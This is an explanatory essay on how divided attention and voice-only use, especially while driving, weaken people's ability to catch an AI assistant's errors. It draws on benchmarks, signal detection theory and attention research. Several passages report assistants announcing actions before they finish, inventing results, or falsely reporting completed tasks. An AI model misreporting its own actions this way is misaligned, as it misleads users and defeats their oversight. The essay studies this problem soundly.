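# How divided attention and voice-only interaction weaken human oversight of AI assistants

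## What a voice-only assistant asks its user to check

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken instructions and answers in synthetic speech. For years these programs handled small chores. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recalls using Apple's assistant Siri for little more than reminders, timers, music and, in the car, text messages. Newer assistants run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can search a person's email, draft a reply or operate other software. Many people talk to them while driving, cooking or walking. These exchanges are *voice-only*, meaning the user hears the output and has no screen to read or cannot safely look at one.

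Human oversight of an assistant means that a person can notice its mistakes and stop them. In voice-only use, the person has to notice them by listening, usually while busy with something else. Oversight then depends on how often such a listener can tell that a spoken statement is false or a proposed action is wrong, and on how much safer the action is once the listener has said "yes".

### What assistants can do in late 2026

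Much of the recent activity in voice assistants is in cars. In October 2026 Google began adding its Gemini assistant to Google Maps on CarPlay, Apple's system for running iPhone apps on a car's display. Drivers can ask in ordinary language about a destination, the weather there or a route without tolls. The full Gemini app followed on 11 November, after ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot had reached CarPlay. It can summarise unread email, brief the driver on the day's calendar and talk through a reply, but it cannot change the music, adjust the air conditioning or control other CarPlay apps (Oberoi, 2026, *Google brings the standalone Gemini app and Gemini Live to Apple CarPlay*). The driver starts Gemini by tapping an icon, and the conversation later appears on the phone, where the driver can read it after parking (Dnistran, *Google’s Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay*).

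Apple rebuilt Siri in the same year, announcing the new version, Siri AI, in June and releasing it in September (Apple, 2026). It looks things up in a user's messages, mail and photos, takes actions across apps, and works through CarPlay, AirPods and the Apple Watch. More control over Apple's own apps will come later, as the title of AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) indicates. AppleInsider's *Siri AI changed how I use my iPhone while driving* (2026) is a first-person account by a driver who used to open CarPlay only for podcasts and navigation and now does more with the phone at the wheel.

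Assistants with wider powers already answer telephones. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a commercial system that identifies a caller, looks up the order, obtains a spoken confirmation and then cancels the order or refunds the money. (The description comes from the vendor, and nobody independent has measured how well the confirmation step works.)

### How often they get things wrong

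The measurement closest to everyday hands-free use is *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested five leading commercial voice agents, or voice systems that can use other software to act. A simulated user spoke to each agent about everyday tasks, including in-car assistance and cooking. A case counted as correct at the first attempt only if the agent chose every required action and got every detail of each one right. The agents did this in 97% to 100% of cases that required a single action, but in only 64% to 89% of cases that required five or six at once.

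Those ranges are more consistent than they may seem. If errors were independent across five actions, getting all five right 64% or 89% of the time would mean getting roughly 9% or 2% of individual actions wrong. So an assistant can get nearly every individual action right and still quite often make a mistake somewhere in a group of them.

He and colleagues used clean audio and mock software, which probably made the agents look more capable than they would be in real use. Road noise could make them perform worse. In an earlier round of tests for *𝜏-voice*, Sierra's benchmark of spoken customer service, every provider's score fell when Sierra added noise, varied accents and natural interruptions.

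Agents do much worse on harder tasks. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents in 3,825 simulated conversations, most of them calls to banks, insurers and similar services over a noisy telephone line. The best agent completed 49% of its tasks. The agents misheard about one in six of the credentials callers spoke to identify themselves. The two leading agents were about half as likely to succeed three times out of three as to succeed once.

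These percentages will soon be out of date. The best score on Sierra's benchmark rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, and He and colleagues cite 84.7% for GPT-Live-1, a voice model that OpenAI opened to developers in September. Wrong actions will probably keep getting rarer, at least on tasks of a given difficulty, while people hand over harder tasks. Listeners will then have to catch a few errors among many correct proposals.

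### Claims, requests and the confirmation gate

A listener has to check two kinds of utterance. In a *claim*, the assistant states something as fact, including what it has done. In a *request*, it asks whether it may take a stated action. The two often come together. Dnistran's *Google Maps Is Getting Gemini AI In CarPlay* describes a demonstration in which a driver asks for the park with the view of Seattle's skyline. Gemini answers that it is Kerry Park, on Queen Anne Hill, and asks, "Would you like me to navigate there?"

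The driver can check the request because she knows whether she wants to go to that park. She asked for the park's name because she did not know it, so she cannot check the claim from memory and will reject it only if it sounds implausible. Maps also drew the route on the display, which helps a driver who can spare a glance and recognises the place. The assistant waits for an answer after a request but not after a claim, so a user who wants to dispute a claim has to interrupt.

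Users have particular reason to doubt an assistant's claim that it has completed an action. In the tests by He and colleagues, two of the five agents repeatedly invented results after the simulated user changed a request, sometimes announcing them before the software had finished running. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested for the same fault in text by giving four language models everyday requests that they had no tools to carry out. In 8.7% of replies, the model reported an action that never happened, along the lines of "Done! I've set a reminder". Another 37.2% promised something the model could not deliver. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found the problem outside the laboratory too, classifying 10.3% of the complaints it studied about AI agents as cases where agents misreported their own actions. This is a share of complaints, not a rate per task, but the complaints do show that people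 discovered the false reports afterwards, when they checked.

In newer systems, one component may speak while another acts, so the assistant's spoken reports can differ from what was done. GPT-Live-1 listens and speaks while a second model reasons and acts, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) presents it as an advantage that the conversation can continue during this work. OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents lists confirming a booking before it has gone through among the things a booking assistant must avoid. A driver can't tell a premature confirmation from a true one by listening. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) needed a full record of each simulated call to a bank's card desk, including every database operation, to tell whether "your card is frozen" was true.

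Requests at least come with a built-in chance to object. A *confirmation gate* is a point at which the assistant must get the user's approval before it acts, whether it asks outright or mentions the detail and waits for an objection. It is one option among several. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a set of 202 test scenarios for voice commands in cars, treats the moment before an action as a choice among seven outcomes:

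- execute the command
- refuse it
- ask for clarification
- require confirmation
- leave the matter to manual control
- start an emergency response
- take no action

Clarification and confirmation put different work on the user. A clarifying question, such as "Which Klein do you mean?", makes the user supply the missing detail. A confirming question, such as "Shall I pay Martin Klein?", supplies the detail and leaves the user to spot a mistake. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, calls for an assistant to clarify doubtful names, codes and values before any irreversible step, on the grounds that mishearing them is common. But an assistant that mishears with confidence won't ask for clarification, so the user's confirmation is the only check left.

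Software, rather than the user, can check the assistant's proposed actions. Because a driver's attention is limited, *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) puts a separate piece of software between the language model and the car. It tests each proposed action against the manufacturer's written policy, including rules on when to ask for confirmation. Software of this kind can establish that the assistant asked for confirmation, but it cannot determine what the driver wanted, so somebody still has to listen to check that the action matches.

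### A driver and one wrong name

In a hypothetical case, a woman driving to work in moderate traffic tells her assistant to pay Marta Klein's invoice and move her three o'clock meeting to Thursday. The assistant mishears the first name and selects Martin Klein, a former colleague in her contacts. It replies: "I've found the contact for the invoice, Martin Klein. I'll pay the 480 euros and move your three o'clock meeting to Thursday. Shall I go ahead?"

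The reply takes roughly ten seconds to speak. It opens with a false claim, and the request that follows is based on that error and would send the money to Martin. The other details (the amount, the meeting and the new day) are as she wanted them, and one "yes" would approve everything, including the payment to Martin.

To catch the mistake, she has to *scrutinise* the reply, which means comparing a claim or request with what she knows or wants in a way that could lead her to reject it. Scrutinising the reply takes six steps.

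1. **Hear the words.** "Martin" has to reach her over the road noise, at a moment when she may be watching a cyclist.
2. **Hold them.** Some eighteen words follow the name before she can answer, and they bring an amount, a time and a day with them.
3. **Recall what she wanted.** Here that is easy, since she said "Marta" less than a minute ago. Had the assistant got the amount wrong, she would need to remember an invoice she opened last week.
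4. **Compare.** Having both names somewhere in her head is not enough. She has to set one against the other, and nothing in the wording of the question tells her that the name is the part to examine.
5. **Decide.** A faint sense that something was off has to be strong enough to act on, given that she may have misheard and that stopping the assistant costs effort.
6. **Answer.** She has to say "no", preferably with the correction, and the assistant has to take it in.

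A spoken objection may not take effect. When the simulated user in He and colleagues' tests withdrew one of five requests midway, four of the agents left the withdrawn item out of their report 85% to 95% of the time, but GPT Live 1.0 did so only 40% of the time. The test measured what the agents reported, not whether they would stop a payment.

Because the steps form a chain, moderate reliability at each can produce poor reliability overall. If, for illustration, the driver completes each step nine times in ten and the steps fail independently, she completes all six about 53% of the time. The steps surely aren't fully independent, since a lane change that disrupts her hearing also disrupts her memory, but reliability still falls across the chain. She can also say "yes" without completing the steps, even if she heard only the rising tone of "Shall I go ahead?".

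### The argument that a busy "yes" is weak oversight

People who argue against relying on such approvals tend not to separate the parts of their argument, which are set out below.

1. Listening to an assistant and doing another task, such as driving, draw on the same limited mental capacity.
2. When that capacity runs short, listeners miss some of what they hear, often without knowing it.
3. Speech is gone once spoken, so a listener cannot go back over a missed or half-remembered detail as a reader can.
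4. People believe an answer more readily when they hear it than when they read it.
5. People who are short of attention tend to accept what they hear and agree to what others ask of them.
6. An assistant that has usually been right gets less checking than it should.
7. A "yes" given without scrutiny sounds like a "yes" given after it, so the assistant cannot tell which one it has received.
8. Therefore a busy listener will approve many wrong requests, and the approval is weak evidence that the action is right.

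Each of the first seven premises is a claim about people or speech that could be false, or true only for some tasks and some listeners. Premises 1 to 3 concern whether the driver hears and remembers the wrong name. If drivers in ordinary traffic heard and remembered nearly everything, the argument would have to rest on premises 4 to 6, which concern what she does with a name she has heard correctly. If either group is true, that might be enough to keep the rate of caught errors low. The argument needs premise 4 least, because a listener who trusted speech no more than text could still miss the error for every other reason on the list.

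If Premise 7 were false, the assistant could discard approvals given without thought and ask again later. It is also the premise that designers can most directly counter, by having the assistant ask questions that an inattentive person could not answer.

Drivers can protect themselves by ignoring the assistant until the next red light, asking it to repeat itself, or refusing anything involving money until they have parked, and some surely do. But these defenses depend on the driver knowing when she is too distracted for the question she has been asked, and premise 2 is a reason to doubt that she does.

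### Measuring how well a listener checks

Two rates together measure how weak a user's approval is. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong claims or requests that the user rejects, and the *false refusal rate* is the share of right ones that the user rejects. The detection rate means little by itself, since a user who rejected everything would score 100%. Psychologists usually call the two rates the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

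A standard way to combine them comes from signal detection theory, which treats a judgement of this kind as picking out a signal from noise. Suppose every request leaves the listener with some impression of wrongness, faint or strong. Wrong requests leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, each spread out in a bell curve of the same width. The listener says "no" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The sensitivity measure *d′* ("d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

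d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is about −0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the listener is as likely to refuse a right request as a wrong one, so the answers don't indicate which requests are right.

Suppose a listener rejects 20% of wrong requests and 5% of right ones, which gives a d′ of −0.84 − (−1.64), or about 0.8. If the assistant asks her to approve 1,000 requests, of which 2% are wrong, she catches 4 of the 20 errors and lets 16 through. She also refuses 49 of the 980 correct requests. Interrupting her 1,000 times therefore reduces the chance that a request is wrong from 2.0% before she answers to 1.7% (16 in 947) once she has approved it.

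Three other invented listeners, facing the same 1,000 requests, help to show what d′ separates.

| Listener | Wrong requests rejected | Right requests rejected | d′ | Errors caught (of 20) | Right requests refused (of 980) | Share of approved requests that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 20% | 5% | 0.8 | 4 | 49 | 1.7% |
| Busy but wary | 50% | 21% | 0.8 | 10 | 206 | 1.3% |
| Attentive | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 18 | 49 | 0.2% |
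| Always says yes | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |

The wary listener catches more than twice as many errors as the busy one, yet she is no better at telling right from wrong. She has lowered her threshold, and she pays for it with 206 needless refusals. Warning people to be careful could easily have this effect. Only the attentive listener has a higher d′, and only her "yes" makes much difference to the odds. (The formula gives no finite answer for someone who never refuses anything, because z has no value at 0%.)

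A more accurate assistant makes the trade-off look worse for the listener. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the busy listener judges requests as before, with the same d′, she refuses about 125 good requests for every error she catches, up from about 12. Almost every refusal is then a mistake, which would give her some reason to stop refusing.

To estimate d′, an experimenter has to give listeners both correct and incorrect requests and record how often they refuse each kind. If a study reports only how many planted errors people caught, readers can't tell whether those people could distinguish errors from correct requests or refused more requests overall.

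## Divided attention: why listening competes with driving

The argument against relying on a busy driver's "yes" starts from the premise that listening to an assistant and driving draw on the same limited mental capacity. *Divided attention* means doing two tasks in the same period, so that they compete for that capacity, and a task's *cognitive load* is how much of it the task uses. It isn't obvious that listening and driving compete much, because the driver steers with her eyes and hands and deals with the assistant through her ears and voice, and most people have talked during many car journeys without incident.

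Everyday impressions of this kind are unreliable, as Pashler argued in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). People rarely notice trouble doing two things at once unless the tasks are physically incompatible or intellectually demanding, such as conversing while adding up a restaurant bill. But in the laboratory, many pairs of very easy tasks interfere badly with each other. Psychologists disagree about why, and two of their explanations lead to different predictions for a driver using a voice assistant.

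### Separate resources for eyes and ears

The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several mental resources and that two tasks conflict to the extent that they need the same ones. This is *multiple resource theory*. Rann and Almor (2022), in *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, list the four distinctions on which its predictions rest:

- the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out a response)
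- the sense (sight or hearing)
- the visual channel (focal vision for detail, or ambient vision for the surroundings)
- the code (spatial or verbal)

Driving is mostly visual and spatial, and an assistant's spoken reply is auditory and verbal, so the theory predicts little conflict between them. It predicts more conflict if the driver has to read the reply on a display, or if the spoken reply is about where things are. This is a standard argument for making in-car assistants voice-based. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites the theory for the idea that people can divide their time better between tasks that use different senses.

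Under this theory, listening still conflicts with driving a little. In the version that *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference* describes, every task draws on a shared pool of general resources as well as the specific ones it needs. Even without that pool, understanding a request and judging a gap in traffic would overlap, because both belong to the perceiving and thinking stage.

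Experiments only partly support the idea that sight and hearing draw on separate attentional resources. In *Auditory Stimulus Detection Partially Depends on Visuospatial Attentional Resources*, people tracked moving objects on a screen while trying to detect faint sounds or visual signals. Tracking made both harder to detect. Watching for visual signals also impaired tracking, but listening for sounds did not, so when people combined tracking with listening, only the listening suffered. In *Audition and vision share spatial attentional resources*, where the second task concerned locations, the two tasks interfered about equally whether people saw or heard the location cues. *Cognitive—Motor Interference in an Ecologically Valid Street Crossing Scenario*, a more realistic experiment, also found no consistent advantage for hearing. Its explanation is that people in a complex scene choose where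 to put their effort, which would make the amount of interference depend less predictably on which sense a task uses.

### Decisions that wait in line

The *central bottleneck* account starts from the observation that when people must respond quickly to each of two signals, say a tone and then a letter, the second response gets slower as the gap between the signals shrinks. This happens even when one signal is heard and the other seen, and when one response is made by hand and the other by voice or foot. Pashler concluded that people can perceive one thing while deciding about another, but make decisions one at a time.

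He compares the decision stage to a bank with a single teller. A customer can fill in a deposit slip while someone else is at the window, but then has to wait until the teller is free. If the customer at the window takes longer, both are delayed by the same amount of time.

Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, built a model on this idea in which each task has three consecutive stages: perception, decision and response. Only the decision stages have to queue. Call the durations of the stages A, B and C, and number the tasks 1 and 2. The time a person takes to respond to the second signal is then

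RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − SOA, A2) + B2 + C2

RT2 is the time from the appearance of the second signal to the second response. SOA ("stimulus onset asynchrony") is the time between the appearance of the two signals. The person can't start deciding about the second signal until they have perceived it, which takes A2, and have finished deciding about the first. They finish that first decision A1 + B1 after the first signal appears, which is A1 + B1 − SOA after the second appears. The formula uses "max" because the second decision can start only at the later of these two moments. The second decision and response then take B2 + C2.

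Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, the decision 200 and the response 100, and that the second signal follows the first by 50 milliseconds. The first decision ends 250 milliseconds after the second signal appears. Perceiving the second signal takes only 100, so the second decision is delayed by 150. The second response is complete after 250 + 200 + 100 = 550 milliseconds, instead of the 400 the task would take alone. If the gap between signals is 200 milliseconds or more, there is no delay.

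Checking an assistant during another task depends a good deal on which mental operations have to wait their turn. Choosing a response and retrieving something from memory both do. In one experiment that Pashler reviews, people had to recall the second word of a memorised pair while busy with another task, and the recall was delayed. Finding a known target in a display seems not to have to wait, but comparing two boxes of nearly equal width does. Language processing can be delayed too. In *Is Immediate Processing of Presupposition Triggers Automatic or Capacity-Limited?*, Schneider, Bade and Janczyk (2020) had people classify a tone while reading a sentence word by word. They looked at words such as "again", which refer the reader back to something earlier. If readers could process "again" automatically, they would do the extra work while waiting for the tone decision to finish, and it would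 add no time. The results suggested that the processing is not automatic, possibly because readers have to search memory for the earlier event.

The driver whose assistant has the wrong payee has to recall that she said "Marta", compare it with "Martin" and decide whether to object. If the bottleneck account is right, each of these steps competes with her decisions about traffic, even though she heard the name instead of reading it.

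Some psychologists doubt that the bottleneck is a fixed feature of the mind. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes both the structural view and accounts in which people process one task at a time as a strategy. In other theories, two decisions share capacity and both slow down. A driver who had a choice would presumably favour the road, so attention to the assistant would suffer on any of these views.

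### Why milliseconds are not enough

The bottleneck can't by itself explain how somebody approves a payment to the wrong person, because a queue alone delays answers without making them wrong. The second customer at the bank has to wait, but the teller still serves him. The delay in the example is 150 milliseconds, and the classic pattern in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* appears only when the two signals are less than about 400 milliseconds apart. The assistant's reply lasts ten seconds, so a driver whose every thought about it ran a fifth of a second late would still have plenty of time to object.

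A delay leads to a missed error only if the driver never finishes checking the waiting item. The item may fade or be displaced by later words before the driver gets to it, because driving keeps requiring more urgent decisions while the assistant keeps talking. The driver may also abandon the check. Pashler suggests that people can drive and think about other things because they keep monitoring the road while they think, and what they see there can interrupt a thought. For safety, he writes, it may be critical that the central operations "can be rapidly and completely aborted" when a pedestrian appears. But if the driver was comparing "Martin" with "Marta" when that happened, they may not go back to the comparison.

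This is conjecture, because experiments on single responses that take under a second don't test what happens to a ten-second message. But they give a reason to expect competition between listening and driving where multiple resource theory predicts little. Measuring the size of that competition in a moving car requires a method that works over minutes of ordinary driving.

### Gemini Live on the road

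Researchers usually measure how much mental capacity an activity takes up with the *detection response task*, or DRT. Participants get a small signal every few seconds and press a button when they notice it. The more capacity their other activities take up, the more signals they miss and the more slowly they respond to the rest.

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested drivers on public roads as they used Gemini Live, the spoken-conversation mode of Google's assistant. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a switch strapped to a finger of the left hand. A press more than two and a half seconds after the vibration began counted as a miss. Eye-tracking glasses recorded glances at the car's display.

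The researchers recruited 32 licensed drivers around Bowie, Maryland, aiming for a final sample of 24, and excluded six for reasons that included poor driving, leaving early and equipment failure. That should leave 26, but the balanced groups in the paper (three women and three men in each of four age bands from 18 to 60) add up to 24, and according to the abstract, 32 drivers completed the tasks. All the drivers already used a voice assistant at least three times a week. They drove a route that took a little over an hour, with no highways and a top speed limit of 45 miles per hour.

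Each driver did five tasks, with a route showing on the display throughout.

| Task | What the driver did | Signals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual guidance | Followed the route on the display for five minutes, with spoken directions off | 28.7% |
| Hands-free call | Talked to an experimenter for about a minute and a half at a time | 43.1% |
| Gemini Live, single-turn | Asked for one answer, in about half a minute | 44.5% |
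| Gemini Live, multi-turn | Conversed for two rounds or more, just over two minutes on average | 43.0% |
| Memory task | Judged sums true or false while memorising a word after each | 52.3% |

Talking to Gemini thus distracted drivers about as much as talking to a person on the phone. Either conversation raised the miss rate by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with only following a route, and the evidence for that increase is strong. The paper also ranks both kinds of Gemini conversation as less demanding than the memory task, but the difference was not statistically significant for single-turn exchanges. Longer conversations didn't become more demanding as they went on, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes.

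The study may have missed a real difference between Gemini and the phone call. Monk and colleagues point out that the DRT separates very easy tasks from very hard ones well but is weaker at telling moderate loads apart. The baseline miss rate was also high, as these drivers missed more than a quarter of the signals when nobody was talking to them.

The researchers chose times and roads with little traffic, so the driving was easy, and their rules allowed them to exclude trials in unusually difficult traffic. When a student driver stopped suddenly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the conversation until the participant felt ready to resume, whereas an assistant on an ordinary commute would probably have kept talking.

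The drivers' own ratings are perhaps the most telling result for oversight. They rated whether each task took a lot of mental effort, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, and the median was 1 for following the route, for the phone call and for the conversation with Gemini. Only the memory task felt hard. Yet their misses rose by half during the conversations, compared with following the route. This suggests that a driver who judges by feel whether she has enough attention for a question about money would get little warning when she doesn't.

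The researchers were less concerned about the glances. Drivers' average glances at the display lasted between half and three quarters of a second, well below the two-second limit set by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA wrote that limit for screens and buttons and has published no guidelines for voice. It also wants at least 85% of drivers to keep their total time looking away below 12 seconds per task, and only the single-turn exchanges met that. The longer conversations and the phone calls passed an older industry limit of 20 seconds.

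Google hired Exponent, a consulting firm, to assess its assistant and paid for the work. It also helped conceive the study, supplied a pre-release version of the assistant and had a say in the decision to submit the paper. Two of the five authors work for Google. This doesn't make the miss rates wrong, and they are not especially flattering, but it is a reason to examine closely the conclusion that assistants of this kind place no more demand on drivers than "established, low-risk hands-free benchmarks" and that the findings support their safe deployment in cars. The study recorded no crashes and reports nothing on braking or lane keeping. Its argument is that Gemini should be safe because it demands about as much attention as a hands-free call, and other research finds that hands-free calls don't cause crashes.

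### The AAA and Utah studies

An earlier series of experiments found a similar level of distraction from conversation but led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Between 2013 and 2017, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the American motorists' association, published studies by David Strayer, Joel Cooper and others at the University of Utah that rated mental distraction on a five-point scale. Listening to the radio or an audiobook is about category 1, a phone conversation is category 2, and sending texts by voice on an error-free system is category 3. Category 5 is a laboratory test designed to overload attention. AAA considers category 2 and above potentially dangerous.

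A phone conversation, which the Google study uses as its low-risk benchmark, therefore falls within the range AAA considers dangerous. Both groups agree that conversation takes up attention, but they disagree about whether it takes up enough to make driving less safe.

In the 2014 round, the AAA Foundation's *Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* compared the voice systems of six cars, rating Toyota's 1.7 for distraction and Chevrolet's 3.7. Choosing music took 22 seconds with Toyota's system and 43 with Chevrolet's. The systems ranked in the same order by errors as by distraction. Using a synthetic voice instead of a recorded human one made no difference. Simple commands, such as changing the temperature, demanded about as much mental effort as listening to an audiobook, while composing replies to messages raised the rating from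 category 2 to category 3.

A year later the team tested ten new cars with 257 drivers and three phone assistants with another 65. The best car rated 2.4 and the worst 4.6, with Google Now, Siri and Microsoft's Cortana in between. Automotive Fleet's *Driver Distractions Extend 27 Seconds Beyond Act* (2015) reported that potentially unsafe levels of distraction persisted after drivers finished a voice task, for up to 27 seconds with the worst systems and more than 15 seconds with the best. At the test speed of 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 300 metres in 27 seconds.

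Those outdated systems needed fixed phrases, often misheard drivers and made them repeat themselves, which caused a good part of the load. The 27-second figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the assistants of 2026. The link between errors and load may well carry over, because an assistant that gets something wrong gives the driver extra work just when she needs capacity to notice the mistake. If newer assistants cause a milder form of the lingering distraction, waiting for a red light before dealing with the assistant would also help less, because the driver could still be distracted when the light turns green, as AAA's president warned at the time.

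### Crash risk and drowsy drivers

The best evidence against AAA's reading comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in people's own cars or trucks and record months of everyday driving. They then compare what drivers were doing just before crashes and near-crashes with what they were doing the rest of the time. Monk and colleagues cite a series of these studies, from 2006 to 2024. Risk was higher when drivers looked at or handled a device, but in none of the studies was it higher when they talked, by phone or with a passenger. Gregory Fitch, one of the Google authors, also wrote or co-wrote some of these studies, though many other researchers contributed to the series.

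Controlled experiments have repeatedly found that conversation, whether by phone or with a passenger, slows drivers' reactions to hazards and makes them miss things at the edge of their vision. Speaking impairs driving somewhat more than listening does.

Both sets of findings can be true if drivers compensate. They may leave a longer gap to the car in front, slow down, or stop talking during a difficult manoeuvre. Strayer, of the Utah studies, has suggested this. Drivers also choose when to call, and many will choose a quiet stretch of road, which makes calling appear less risky. Participants in the Gemini study could not choose, because the experimenter told them when to start.

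Conversation can even improve a drowsy person's driving. Drowsiness contributes to about one in five crashes, according to ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025). Researchers from Britain and China had people drive a simulator late at night while they ignored a voice assistant, listened to it passively, listened for meaning, repeated its phrases or answered its questions. Repeating and answering worked best, leaving drivers less sleepy, steadier in their lane and more attentive to the road.

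Bond and colleagues found a similar result in a study that did not involve sleepiness. Forty people drove a moving simulator with no assistant, with one that played scripted lines, and with one based on ChatGPT that could hold a conversation. They accelerated, braked and steered most evenly with the ChatGPT version. They also rated it more competent than the scripted one and trusted it more.

These results limit the first premise. Listening competes most with driving when the driving is demanding, and much of an ordinary journey isn't demanding. A tired driver on an empty motorway isn't short of mental capacity in the way a driver at a busy junction is, and talking with the assistant may leave her more alert for their next exchange.

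### A safe drive and a careful answer

Studies of crash risk examine whether conversation makes drivers neglect the road, but oversight of an AI assistant depends on whether driving makes them neglect the conversation. When drivers don't have enough attention for both, they have to neglect one, and a sensible driver will neglect the conversation.

Suppose a lorry pulls in ahead while the assistant is naming Martin Klein as the payee. The driver brakes and checks her mirror, so she misses the name but clearly hears the next question, "Shall I go ahead?" She says yes, and the money goes to the wrong man. In a naturalistic driving study, this would count as an uneventful trip and as evidence that hands-free talk is harmless. Another driver might concentrate on the invoice, catch the error and brake late, and in the same study her trip would look like the less safe one.

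If talking drivers don't crash more often because they compensate, the crash data are no evidence that they consider an assistant's requests carefully before approving them. Slowing down doesn't reduce their scrutiny of the assistant, but tuning out of the conversation does, so the drivers with the best safety records could be the ones who listen least.

The detection response task (DRT) doesn't measure how well drivers scrutinize what a voice assistant tells them, so critics of these assistants should be careful about citing it. A driver who misses 43% of the vibrations on her collarbone has little attention to spare, but the figure doesn't show what is using the rest. She may have missed them because she was listening closely to Gemini. In that case, a high miss rate would accompany good scrutiny, and her driving or her button presses would suffer.

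Monk and colleagues measured load and glances and asked the drivers for their opinions. The drivers talked with Gemini about topics that they chose or the experimenter suggested, and the researchers did not score whether Gemini's answers were true or whether the drivers took them in. Most drivers strongly agreed that Gemini had accomplished what they asked, but this reflects their impression while driving rather than a check of Gemini's answers.

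To test scrutiny, an experimenter could measure each driver's d′ for the same assistant's requests on the same road, once with the car parked and once in traffic. The difference would be the effect of driving on scrutiny. None of the road or simulator studies described here did this, so any estimate has to come from experiments on how much people take in from speech while doing something else.

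## What a busy listener misses

Most experiments on talking while driving measure how well people drive. A smaller number measure how well they listen, and these suggest three ways a busy person can fail to take in speech. She may not hear it, she may hear the words but not understand them well enough to remember what she was told, or she may understand them but not realize that something is wrong.

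If the driver whose assistant picked Martin Klein instead of Marta missed the whole reply, she wouldn't answer, and the assistant could ask again. If she missed only the name, as when the lorry pulled in ahead of her, she might well say yes. She might also say yes after hearing the name clearly enough to repeat it, because she can repeat "Martin Klein" without checking whether he is the person she meant. Taking in part of a request is therefore more dangerous than taking in none of it, although the best-known experiments are about people who miss a sound completely.

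### Sounds that go unheard

People sometimes fail to hear a clearly audible sound because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call *inattentional deafness*. Macdonald and Lavie (2011) demonstrated this in *Visual perceptual load induces inattentional deafness*. Participants saw a series of crosses on a screen, each with one blue arm and one green arm. Some had the easy task of saying which arm was blue. Others had to say which arm was slightly longer, which takes close attention. On the last trial, a short tone played through their headphones while the cross was showing, and the experimenter then asked whether they had heard anything different.

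*The unnoticed zoo*, a later paper on the same phenomenon, reports that in one of the experiments, 21 of 28 people doing the easy task reported the tone, compared with only 7 doing the hard one. Across the experiments, up to 79% of people missed it during the hard task. Poor hearing can't explain this. Scientific American's *Hey, Did You Hear?* says that everyone did one more trial in which they ignored the cross and just listened, and that the researchers replaced anyone who still couldn't hear the tone. The effect was weaker but still present when both groups judged length and only the size of the length difference varied.

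Nobody had told these participants to expect a tone, whereas a driver who has just given an order is waiting for a reply. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, tested people who were expecting a tone. Their participants searched a display while listening for a tone that they knew would come on half the trials. A harder search still made them less sensitive to the tone, not just more reluctant to report hearing it. This happened even when they answered about the tone first and so had no time to forget it.

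*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect in a more realistic job. Twenty people played air traffic controller, guiding one or two aircraft on a screen and responding to visual notifications about others. Meanwhile, they heard a stream of two kinds of tones and had to report the rarer kind. They missed 2% of those tones when they had nothing else to do, 29% while guiding one aircraft, and 46% while guiding two.

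The number of other aircraft on the display, 7 or 21, made no difference. In this experiment, the effect depended on how much people had to think about, not how much they had to look at, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on crosses. *The unnoticed zoo* adds that Murphy and colleagues ran four experiments using hearing alone and never found an effect of perceptual load. So psychologists haven't settled which kind of demand causes the deafness. It is safer for a driver to assume that either could, and that she may miss a sound while working out where to turn, even if the road looks quiet.

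### Alarms in the cockpit

In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues (2014) used a sound that pilots have every reason to act on, unlike a laboratory tone, which means nothing to the listener. Twenty-eight general aviation pilots each made two landings in a flight simulator. During each landing an alarm went off, which signalled a problem with the landing gear, according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). One landing was calm. In the other, the alarm came while the pilot was fighting windshear, a sudden change in the wind.

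Every pilot noticed the alarm in calm weather. In the windshear, 11 of them (39%) neither reported it nor reacted appropriately. Three of those 11 had already heard the alarm that day in the calm landing, while the other eight heard it for the first time in the windshear. If half the pilots flew the landings in each order, as would be usual, prior exposure cut the miss rate from about 57% to 21%. A user may likewise find it easier to hear a request that she has heard many times in the same form, although she may also pay less attention to its content.

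In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, researchers recorded pilots' brain activity during real flights. Missed and detected alarms produced different responses between 120 and 230 milliseconds after the sound began, which is probably too early for a considered decision to ignore the alarm. This is evidence against the usual explanation in aviation, that a pilot who doesn't react heard the alarm but decided to deal with something else first, such as the wind.

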